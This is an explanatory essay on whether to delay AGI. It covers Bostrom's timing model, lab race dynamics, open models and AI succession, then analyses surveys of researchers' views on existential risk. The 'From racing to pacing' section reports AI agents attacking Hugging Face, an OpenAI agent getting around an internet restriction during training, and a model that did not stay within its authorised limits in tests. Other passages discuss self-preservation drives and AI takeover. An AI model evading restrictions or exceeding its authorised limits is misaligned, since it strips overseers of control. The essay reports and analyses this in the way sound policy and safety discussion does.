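Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AGI would one day prevent most deaths from disease and ageing, each year of delay means that some people die whom it could have saved. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives".

Extinction would kill far more people than die in a year, but it is only a possibility. Our World in Data (2023) puts the world's population at around 8.2 billion, and the 60 million people who die each year are 0.73% of that. If AGI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay saves lives on balance only if it cuts the risk of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points. The threshold falls in proportion to the share of deaths AGI would prevent, so if it would prevent half of them, the delay has to cut the risk by more than about 0.37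 points.

Someone who puts the risk at 10%, and expects a year of safety research to bring it down to 9%, should therefore want the delay. Someone who puts it at 1% might not, because even halving that risk lowers it by only half a percentage point. The calculation also depends on what people do with the extra year, since a delay without safety work loses just as many lives and doesn't reduce the risk.

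Slow clinical trials don't weaken the argument, because delaying AGI by a year delays every cure by a year, however long the trials take. It matters more whether AGI would stop ageing or only cure diseases. Most people who die are old, so if AGI only cured diseases, each death prevented might add ten years of life. Extinction would take about forty years from the average person, so counting years instead of deaths lowers the threshold to about 0.2 points. If AGI also stopped ageing, the old would lose as much by dying as the young, and the threshold would stay at about 0.7 points.

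### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI, so his early 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, surprised some of them. Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die during surgery but will certainly die without it. Bostrom thinks this fits better than the usual comparison with Russian roulette, in which a person who refuses to play is safe.

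His first calculation considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it at once would then raise their life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence raised their remaining life expectancy to only 60 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

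Few people face a choice between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait if safety research steadily lowers the risk. These are some of his answers:

| Fall in the risk each year | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
| 1% of its level | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
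| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

The longest delays make sense when research progresses at a moderate pace, because there is no reason to wait if it achieves nothing and no need to wait long if it works very quickly.

The answers depend heavily on how much people value the years of their lives that are far in the future. Bostrom tries a discount rate of 3% a year, which makes each year of life worth slightly less than the one before. At that rate, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and the 97% limit falls to about 44%. With a starting risk of 50% and no progress in safety, the advice changes from launching at once to never launching. Assuming that life after AGI would be better as well as longer shifts the answer back towards launching sooner.

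His model also overstates the harm of waiting. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, which fits an average of 40 years left, but only about 0.73% of people die in a year, because most are young. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting cuts the risk by two percentage points. But in the model, 2.5% of people die during that year who would have had an 80% chance of being saved, which lowers the average chance of being saved by about two points, so the best wait is only eight months. With a death rate of 0.73%, the loss in the first year is about 0.6 points, and the best wait in the same model is more than eleven years. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but slowly at first, so the right answer for these figures is probably much closer to eleven years than to eight months.

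Bostrom's preferred strategy is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before using it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Before AGI exists, safety researchers must work on weaker systems. Once a developer has AGI, researchers can examine it, test it and use it in their work. He expects safety progress to be very fast for weeks or months, fairly fast for about another year, and then slower. The best pause therefore often lasts months or a few years, and in some versions of the model it is better to hurry beforehand to reach this productive period sooner.

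This plan requires a company with a working AGI to delay launching it while competitors catch up. The model also places all the danger at launch, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing.

Bostrom doesn't claim that his model is enough to decide policy. He lists many ways a pause could backfire. It might come too early and discredit later warnings, drive work into secret or military programmes, or turn into a permanent ban. Chips and methods might also keep improving during the pause, causing a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended.

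### What the patient would say

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom names Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, but calls Bostrom's current position "abhorrent". He objects that Bostrom counts the years people would gain but not most of the other things they care about, such as the future of humanity. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He also notes that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone took such a risk.

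The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent, because a patient decides about his own life, while a few companies would be deciding for 8 billion people who want different things. Bostrom himself points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. A healthy 20-year-old has less to lose by waiting, so even on Bostrom's assumptions no date is best for everyone.

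In comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had. Bostrom, replying to a different critic there, wrote that he wouldn't endorse the paper's viewpoint as the whole truth about ethics, though it might be one part of a more plausible view. He has also said that the 97% figure is about whether life expectancy would rise, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading.

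### If future generations count

The argument against delay changes greatly if people who don't yet exist matter too. Bostrom (2003) made this calculation more than twenty years earlier. If civilisation could last for a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point would justify a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that time. A one-year delay would be justified if it reduced the risk by just a ten-millionth of a percentage point. The threshold is seven million times higher when only people alive today count.

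The answer changes even without looking a billion years ahead. If someone gives all future people combined only about ten times the weight of the present population, the break-even for a year's delay falls from 0.7 points to less than 0.07.

Haggstrom calls the 2026 paper's focus on people alive today very uncharacteristic of Bostrom. But Bostrom had already concluded in his 2003 paper that anyone who cares only about existing people should put more weight on speed, because those people need the technology to arrive before they die. In the 2026 paper, he works out that side of the argument in detail. He left the other side for future work, which he says "might never get done".

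Most people probably fall in between. They care about their grandchildren and about humanity surviving, but they don't think a stranger born in a million years matters as much as a sick parent. For them, a delay of a few years is easy to justify if it makes AGI noticeably safer, but a century isn't.

### If careful developers stop

Delay would be a simpler choice if one organisation controlled AI. In a May 2015 email, later released in a lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. The *OpenAI Charter* (2018) makes the argument official, saying that to influence AGI's effects, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities".

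Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and made a similar case for their own company. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, the company acknowledges that it is building what may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better for developers who focus on safety to lead. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable".

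A careful company can reduce the risk of catastrophe by joining the race to build AGI, but only under certain conditions. Suppose the risk is 20% if a careless company builds AGI first and 10% if a careful one does. If the careful company stays out, the risk remains 20%. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%. But another strong competitor makes everyone hurry, and if that haste adds more than five percentage points to the risk, the careful company would have done more good by staying out.

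Nobody has measured how much each company speeds up AGI development, but the history is discouraging. Altman and Musk started OpenAI because they didn't trust Google, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety, and Musk later founded xAI because he distrusted the others. Each company could sincerely claim to be the careful one, but together they created the race that they all now cite as a reason to keep developing AGI.

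Competition has also weakened Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, a promise that was supposed to set it apart. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The change follows from the race argument, since a pause by one company might only hand the lead to another. It also means Anthropic may continue development without adequate safeguards when the race is closest.

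Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by continuing, whatever its rivals do, but all would be safer if they all slowed down. If the comparison is right, the solution is an agreement that lets everyone check whether the others are complying. The race argument then explains why a company keeps building today, but the company also has good reason to help bring about such an agreement. Anyone who thinks that rivals, particularly in China, would cheat has less reason to wait for one.

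### AI as a defence

The argument that AI can strengthen society's defences can appeal to people who accept the danger. Andreessen makes this argument, although he thinks the standard case for existential risk is confused and says in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI won't come alive any more than a toaster will. He expects bad actors to use AI for cyberattacks and to make pathogens, so he wants governments and companies to use it for defence. Bostrom says aligned superintelligence could also help prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

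*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) examines when this argument favours speed. Superintelligence could reduce most other existential risks, so delaying it leaves people exposed to them for longer. Delay lowers the total risk only if the danger from AI is high compared with the others combined. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk from AI over the next century at one in ten and the risk from engineered pandemics at one in thirty. Spread evenly, the pandemic risk is about 0.03 percentage points a year. On those figures, a year's delay is worth the extra exposure if it makes AI even slightly safer. Someone who thinks AI is much safer than Ord does, or pandemics much more likely, could conclude the opposite.

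Developers can also build defences without hurrying towards AGI. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software, more than other technologies. An AI defender protects people only if they can trust it. If developers don't know how to align AI, a more powerful defender adds to the danger.

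LeCun is more concerned about who owns the technology. In October 2023 he warned on social media that if campaigns about extinction succeeded, "a small number of companies will control AI", which he called a catastrophe. He wants companies to publish their models so that anyone can study, change and run them. Someone who fears AI takeover can share this worry, because a company or government with the only superintelligence might become impossible to remove from power.

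Publishing a model gives more people access to it, and nobody can then withdraw it or make its users install new monitoring. Suppose each organisation with a dangerous model has a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe with it. With ten such organisations the yearly risk is about 1%, and with a hundred it is almost 10%, unless defences improve as fast as access spreads. Open development also makes a coordinated slowdown harder, because more people would have to agree to it.

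Developers also disagree about this. In July 2026 several AI companies supported a letter praising open models, but Anthropic didn't sign it. Anthropic later said it had never called for a ban on open models, but it warned that criminals could misuse powerful AI and that authoritarian governments could build better models than America's. It wanted a crackdown on rivals who train their models on the output of leading ones. LeCun and Anthropic both fear that the wrong people will control AI, but they propose almost opposite remedies.

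### Would it matter if machines replaced us?

The last argument is that losing control would not necessarily be a disaster. When Sutton announced his 2023 talk, he said people should "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect this succession: humanity has no single authority or shared view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions, they won't stop at the human level, and over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. He said the result would be "succession to AI or to AI-enabled, augmented humans".

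Much of this is the standard argument for existential risk, stated cheerfully. Sutton differs in thinking that people can choose to see the machines as their offspring and be proud of them, as parents are proud of children who do things their parents never could.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that formed in 2022, draws on physics and markets to reach a similar view. Its founders describe civilisation as a process that spreads intelligence and captures energy, and they want to speed it up. Their *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) states that the movement "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Many people who use the label just want faster growth and less regulation, so it is weak evidence that someone would accept human extinction.

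Some moral theories support the idea that AI could be a worthy successor to humanity. If what matters is the amount of happiness in the universe, and machines could be happy, it shouldn't matter what the happy beings are made of. In his 2003 argument, Bostrom treats extinction as the loss of everything that might have followed. But AI that replaced humanity could build a civilisation of its own, and the loss would be total only if that civilisation were worth little.

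A future run by machines might be worth little. The machines might feel nothing, or fill the universe with something as pointless as paper clips. Nobody knows how to tell whether a machine is conscious, so it is too early to be confident either way. Machines that killed people to replace them would also be unlike children, who don't normally kill their parents for an inheritance. Even if the successors were wonderful, their arrival could be a terrible crime against people alive today, most of whom have never agreed to it.

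Even someone who would welcome good AI successors has reason to be patient while it is uncertain what the successors would be like. If their civilisation might last a billion years, a one-percentage-point improvement in the odds that it is worth having would justify millions of years of delay, by the same arithmetic that Bostrom used for people. Succession might make the loss of human control acceptable, but it gives no reason to hurry. Someone who wants a quick handover needs another argument, such as the lives that AGI could save by arriving sooner.

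### From racing to pacing

In 2026, several people who had relied on the race argument began asking for a way out of the race. On 28 July, employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that its abilities could then grow "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

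The open letter had 1,134 signatures when it came out, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison later counted 1,324. Amodei signed, as did two of his co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark. Fortune (2026) also lists Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The next day Altman told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

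The signatories said that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. Axios reports that they explicitly accepted that no single company could realistically stop alone. The letter therefore fits the race argument well, since companies would keep building while governments prepare a way to slow all of them. But that preparation could take a long time, and the race could continue until it is finished.

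That could be a long time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a day to say hello.

On 12 September Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman promised OpenAI would do the same, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Ten days later Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5.

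The companies stopped some of their work. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September an OpenAI agent got around a restriction on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, and any testing or use that let them operate software tools, until it had better safeguards. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

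OpenAI took these steps without waiting for its competitors, so a leading company can evidently pause on its own, at least briefly. But OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong, and a delay of a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the lead.

Governments have offered little of the coordination requested in the letter. In late September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on superintelligence, and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Trump had said days earlier that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes".

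Developers were no more united than governments. Meta's chief scientist had signed the July letter, but in September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. The signatories chose to sign and were a small fraction of the people who work at these companies, so we can't infer from their number what the typical developer believes. But the signatures do show that developers aren't all sceptics. Some of the people building AI fastest accept much of the standard case, and disagree with those who want to stop mainly about what stopping would lead to.

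## What do surveys show about what AI researchers believe and know?

Surveys can reach researchers who would never sign an open letter. Two teams have each surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and their results look contradictory. In one survey, half the researchers put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5% or more. In the other, only about 3% mentioned existential risk when asked what worried them most about AI.

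### Where the 5% figure comes from

Katja Grace, who has published her own objections to the standard case, leads the longest-running survey. Her group, AI Impacts, has run it four times, questioning researchers who publish in leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024.

Grace explains the method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In 2023 her team wrote to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had published in any of six conferences or journals. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. The team offered payment, and about 15% of those invited took part.

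Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Median answer, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | None | 10% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 5% |

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the first question. The mean is much higher than the median because some researchers gave very high figures. For example, ten people who answered 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% would have a median of 5% and a mean of about 16%. The 5% median therefore does not show how widely researchers disagreed. AI Impacts reported that between a third and a half of respondents gave 10% or more, depending on the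 question. About 68% of respondents thought that human-level AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of them still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Newspapers often shortened the result to a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity. Grace acknowledges that this can mislead, because the question also covers outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control. Some respondents wrote that they were thinking of something other than extinction, and nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to extinction.

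### How much the wording matters

The three answers are inconsistent. Extinction from losing control of AI is one form of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two, yet its median was twice as high. The team assigned the questions at random, so the groups probably held similar views beforehand. Naming a cause may make the disaster easier to imagine. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because people favor round numbers and a slight shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%.

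Forecasts of when AI will match people vary even more with the wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reported that researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047. When asked about machines being able to take over every occupation, researchers gave an even chance by 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, but they are 69 years apart.

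Grace also discusses a much larger effect, found in an experiment by Karger and colleagues. They first gave people examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for the risk of extinction in the form "1 in X". The answers were nearly a million times lower than the usual ones. This suggests that some people who write "5%" mean only that something is possible but unlikely.

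Grace doubts that this explains her results. Someone who believed the risk was one in a million and wanted to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. It is hard to see why they would write 5%, and harder still to explain the many answers of 10% or more this way. She adds that, as far as she knows, researchers have seen the effect only once. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that respondents meant what they wrote, but a sincere guess can still be a poor forecast. Grace herself says the numbers are rough estimates and that experts' predictions are often inconsistent.

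She also thinks they are useful as evidence that some people who work in AI worry about existential risk. People used to claim that nobody in the field did, which would have been reassuring if true. Even if every researcher who ignored the survey invitation thought the risk was zero, well over a thousand published researchers would still have put it at 5% or more.

### Dietterich's complaint

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 survey questions after reading them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he complained that many came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that almost any answer to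 such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

Survey answers depend on what respondents are told to assume. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The three extinction questions in the 2023 survey include no assumption about AI progress, so a researcher who thought that nobody would ever build human-level AI could answer 0%.

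Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part in the survey. He objected that it encouraged "baseless speculation" because it didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. However, the one wording that specified a cause, people's inability to control AI, produced the higher median. More detail might have made respondents more careful or more worried.

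Dietterich also doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risk carefully, and this criticism is harder to answer. The survey didn't ask them to justify their figures, and the results support him. Grace's team asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", meaning that the subject had come up in a few conversations at most, the median was also 5%. Many respondents probably guessed on the spot.

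### Who answers

Grace also uses this result to rebut the criticism that worried researchers are more likely to take the survey and so inflate the average. She accepts that people who work on AI safety probably are more likely to respond. But only about 10% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, and people who have barely thought about AI's risks are unlikely to respond out of fear. If the median is 5% even among these people, activists can't be the reason for it.

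The survey also can't have lost many people when they discovered that it covered extinction, because about 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. Other differences in who responded were small or would have made the survey's estimates of the risk too low. For example, researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia were less likely than average to take part, but those who did gave higher estimates.

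The 85% who didn't respond may still hold different views from those who did. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't answer emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She told Scientific American that surveys like this probably attract junior researchers, who get less email or are more eager to be heard. She also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, where researchers might have different concerns.

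Survey results can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience at an event at Harvard University gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event began. People who attend an event about AI risk are more likely to be worried about it, although the altered wording and two more years of progress in AI may also have raised the figure.

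### Have researchers become more worried?

AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The median estimate for the chance of extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The apparent doubling of the median since 2023 is weak evidence that researchers became more worried. One of the three wordings of the question in 2023 already had a median of 10%, and the mean for the first wording was nearly as high as the new mean. The new median is based on 1,489 answers, from almost everyone who took the survey, so it may combine several wordings. About a tenth of the people contacted responded this time, down from 15%.

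Researchers answered all of these questions long before agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that almost 40% wanted developers of the most advanced AI to slow down. About 30% thought it highly plausible that AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. Yet nearly half expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. We can't tell from this poll whether the attack changed anyone's mind, because none of the earlier surveys asked quite the same questions, and even a perfectly random sample of 103 people could be off by almost ten percentage points either way.

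### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) suspected that a few outspoken people were keeping most AI researchers from being heard. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's summer 2024 survey of more than 4,000 researchers. The survey asked "What worries you most about AI?" and let people answer in their own words, rather than asking them for a probability.

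One of the team, Ananya Karanam, read the 3,718 answers and sorted them by topic. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* lists the most common worries as malicious use (10.6%), other misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came to 3.4%, slightly behind privacy and slightly ahead of people using AI where they don't need it. Another 1.4% said nothing worried them, and 1% worried that progress might slow down.

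The UCL team asked researchers only for their greatest worry, and a person can be concerned about many things, so Karanam goes too far when she answers her own question with the subtitle "Our survey suggests not". Suppose a researcher is certain that AI will spread misinformation and thinks there is a 5% chance that it will destroy humanity. She might well name misinformation in the UCL survey, since it is already happening, and answer 5% in the AI Impacts survey. If every researcher thought as she does, nobody in the UCL survey would name extinction, but the AI Impacts median would be 5%.

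The low figure also depends on how Karanam divided the topics. She put "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" under existential risk, but had separate headings for alignment and control (4.0%) and for disempowerment (1.0%). The standard argument for existential risk involves all three, which add up to 8.4%, about the same as misinformation. The true combined share is probably lower, because one answer could count under several headings (the published percentages add up to about 137%). Some people who mentioned alignment may also have meant ordinary mistakes, such as a bank using a badly designed program to approve loans.

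Grace criticises UCL's methods too. Only 4% of the people UCL contacted responded, and the team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys. Grace runs the rival survey, so she isn't neutral, but a response rate of 4% leaves more room for bias than one of 15%.

An open question is a good way to learn how researchers rank their worries, because it shows what comes to mind without prompting, but they may not mention every danger they think is real. A question about probability can get a figure from someone who has never thought about the danger and won't think about it again. Together, the two surveys suggest that most AI researchers think catastrophe is possible but few spend much time worrying about it.

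According to Tech Brew (2025), the UCL team interpreted its results as support for the idea that "distance lends enchantment". The team found that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain than the public debate suggests. If the team is right, confident statements from either side of that debate are a poor guide to what the typical researcher thinks.

### From Gates's interviews to Field's nine statements

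Neither survey shows much about why researchers hold their views. In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented the standard arguments for existential risk, and asked what they thought. Gates found that they preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing. This is a problem for proponents, because much of the best-known writing on the subject, including Bostrom's, is philosophical.

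During an AI safety research fellowship in Cambridge, Severin Field used 42 of these interviews to design a survey, reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). He had the language model Claude extract the main objections from the transcripts, then turned the nine most common into statements that people could agree or disagree with. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

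The averages in this table are on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement, shortened | Share who agree | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 57% | 4.3 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.6 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
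| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 43% | 1.6 | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.3 | 2.9 | 2.7 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.7 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

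The 77% and the 43% add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of respondents must think both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them. These views are compatible, just as a structural engineer may think that newspapers exaggerate the danger of bridges collapsing and still want engineers to worry about it. Quoting either figure alone could therefore mislead readers about what experts believe.

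The group averages come from very few people. Field's percentages for respondents' jobs are consistent with 86 answers, 14 of them from people in industry. The safety researchers' averages are all whole numbers of sevenths (1.57 is 11 divided by 7), which suggests that only seven safety researchers answered. Most of them came from the same fellowship as Field, so they may have read the same things and discussed them with one another.

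Fourteen people can't represent the industry that is trying to build AGI, but the larger surveys give no sign that its researchers are unusually sceptical. In the UCL survey, Karanam found that about the same share named existential risk in industry as in universities. AI Impacts reported that the median estimate in 2023 was at least 5% in both. Neither comparison separates out the few companies with the most advanced systems. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (August 2026) reported on interviews with 25 researchers and wrote that those at the top AI companies worry more about automating their own job than any other.

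Palisade Research, a non-profit, has published interviews with twelve current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. But Smartmania notes that Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts, and that safety teams are overrepresented. No survey has yet asked a representative sample of these companies' staff.

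### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Field found that people who agreed with one sceptical statement tended to agree with others. Those who expected AI to remain a tool without goals were more likely to think that people can always turn it off and that the risks are overstated, a view he calls "controllable tool". People who expected self-preservation drives to emerge were more likely to want technical researchers to be concerned, a view he calls "uncontrollable agent".

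People who held the first view tended to want AGI sooner. Field asked whether people should build AGI never, eventually but not soon, soon, or as fast as possible. On the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AI, those who chose "soon" averaged 3.4 out of 5, and those who chose "never" averaged 1.8. Beliefs about control may shape preferences about speed, since someone who thinks AI can always be turned off has less reason to wait. But people who want AGI soon for other reasons might also find it comfortable to believe that they could turn it off.

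Field describes the two views as distinct worldviews, but his evidence doesn't show that researchers divide into two camps with few people in between. He counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25 and unlikely to be due to chance. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and at 0.25, many people hold one belief without the other. Even on whether future AIs will be mere tools, the average answer was almost exactly in the middle of the scale.

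### How many know the argument?

Field also asked how well people knew four terms from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. He writes in his abstract that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence, but that figure makes researchers look more ignorant than they are. In his detailed results, 21% knew the term well or fairly well, about 16% knew it a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The 37% in the first two groups had therefore heard of it, as had an unknown part of the 63%.

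Knowledge of the other safety terms varied widely. About 47% of respondents knew the alignment problem well or fairly well, compared with 23% for scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors) and 8% for coherent extrapolated volition (the proposal that AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed). Few people would be expected to know the last term unless they had read a good deal about AI safety. Respondents also had gaps in ordinary machine learning. For example, 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, a statistical tool.

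Field asked people to rate how well they knew each term, but didn't test their understanding. Someone can understand that a robot can't fetch coffee when it is switched off without knowing that this is an example of instrumental convergence. This seems to be common, because 51% of respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge in advanced AI, more than twice as many as said they knew the term well.

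### Does ignorance cause scepticism?

People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23, so knowledge of the term statistically explains about 5% of the variation in people's answers. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest, but that 15% was only three or four people.

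Field concludes that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. That may be true, but his correlation can't show it. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about AI safety, so concern could lead to knowledge. People who work in AI safety might also pick up both the terms and the worries from colleagues.

The seven safety researchers could account for much of the correlation by themselves. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on Field's 0-to-4 familiarity scale and knowing the term made no difference to anyone else's opinion. On plausible assumptions about how the other answers were spread, the gap between the seven and everyone else would still produce a correlation of roughly −0.15 to −0.2. The result for scalable oversight depends a little less on these seven. None of them could have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because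 their average was too low. Even if all seven knew the term, leaving them out would have raised the 15% only to a little over 20%, still well below 41%.

The answers also suggest that safety researchers and academics disagree mainly about whether people can turn AI off, with averages of 1.3 and 2.9. Their averages were close on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, at 3.7 and 3.4, even though academics were much less likely to know the theory behind that prediction. With so few safety researchers, this is only weak evidence, but it fits LeCun's 2019 reply to Russell, which relied mainly on engineers' ability to build in safeguards.

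Some respondents to Field's survey also plainly disagreed in their written comments. One argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that current language models have "no intrinsic motivations or objectives". Another thought neural networks could never produce AGI. A third objected to predicting AI's future by extending a graph, because the same reasoning applied to computer chips would eventually predict transistors smaller than the laws of physics allow. These people may be wrong, but teaching them the term "instrumental convergence" wouldn't answer their objections.

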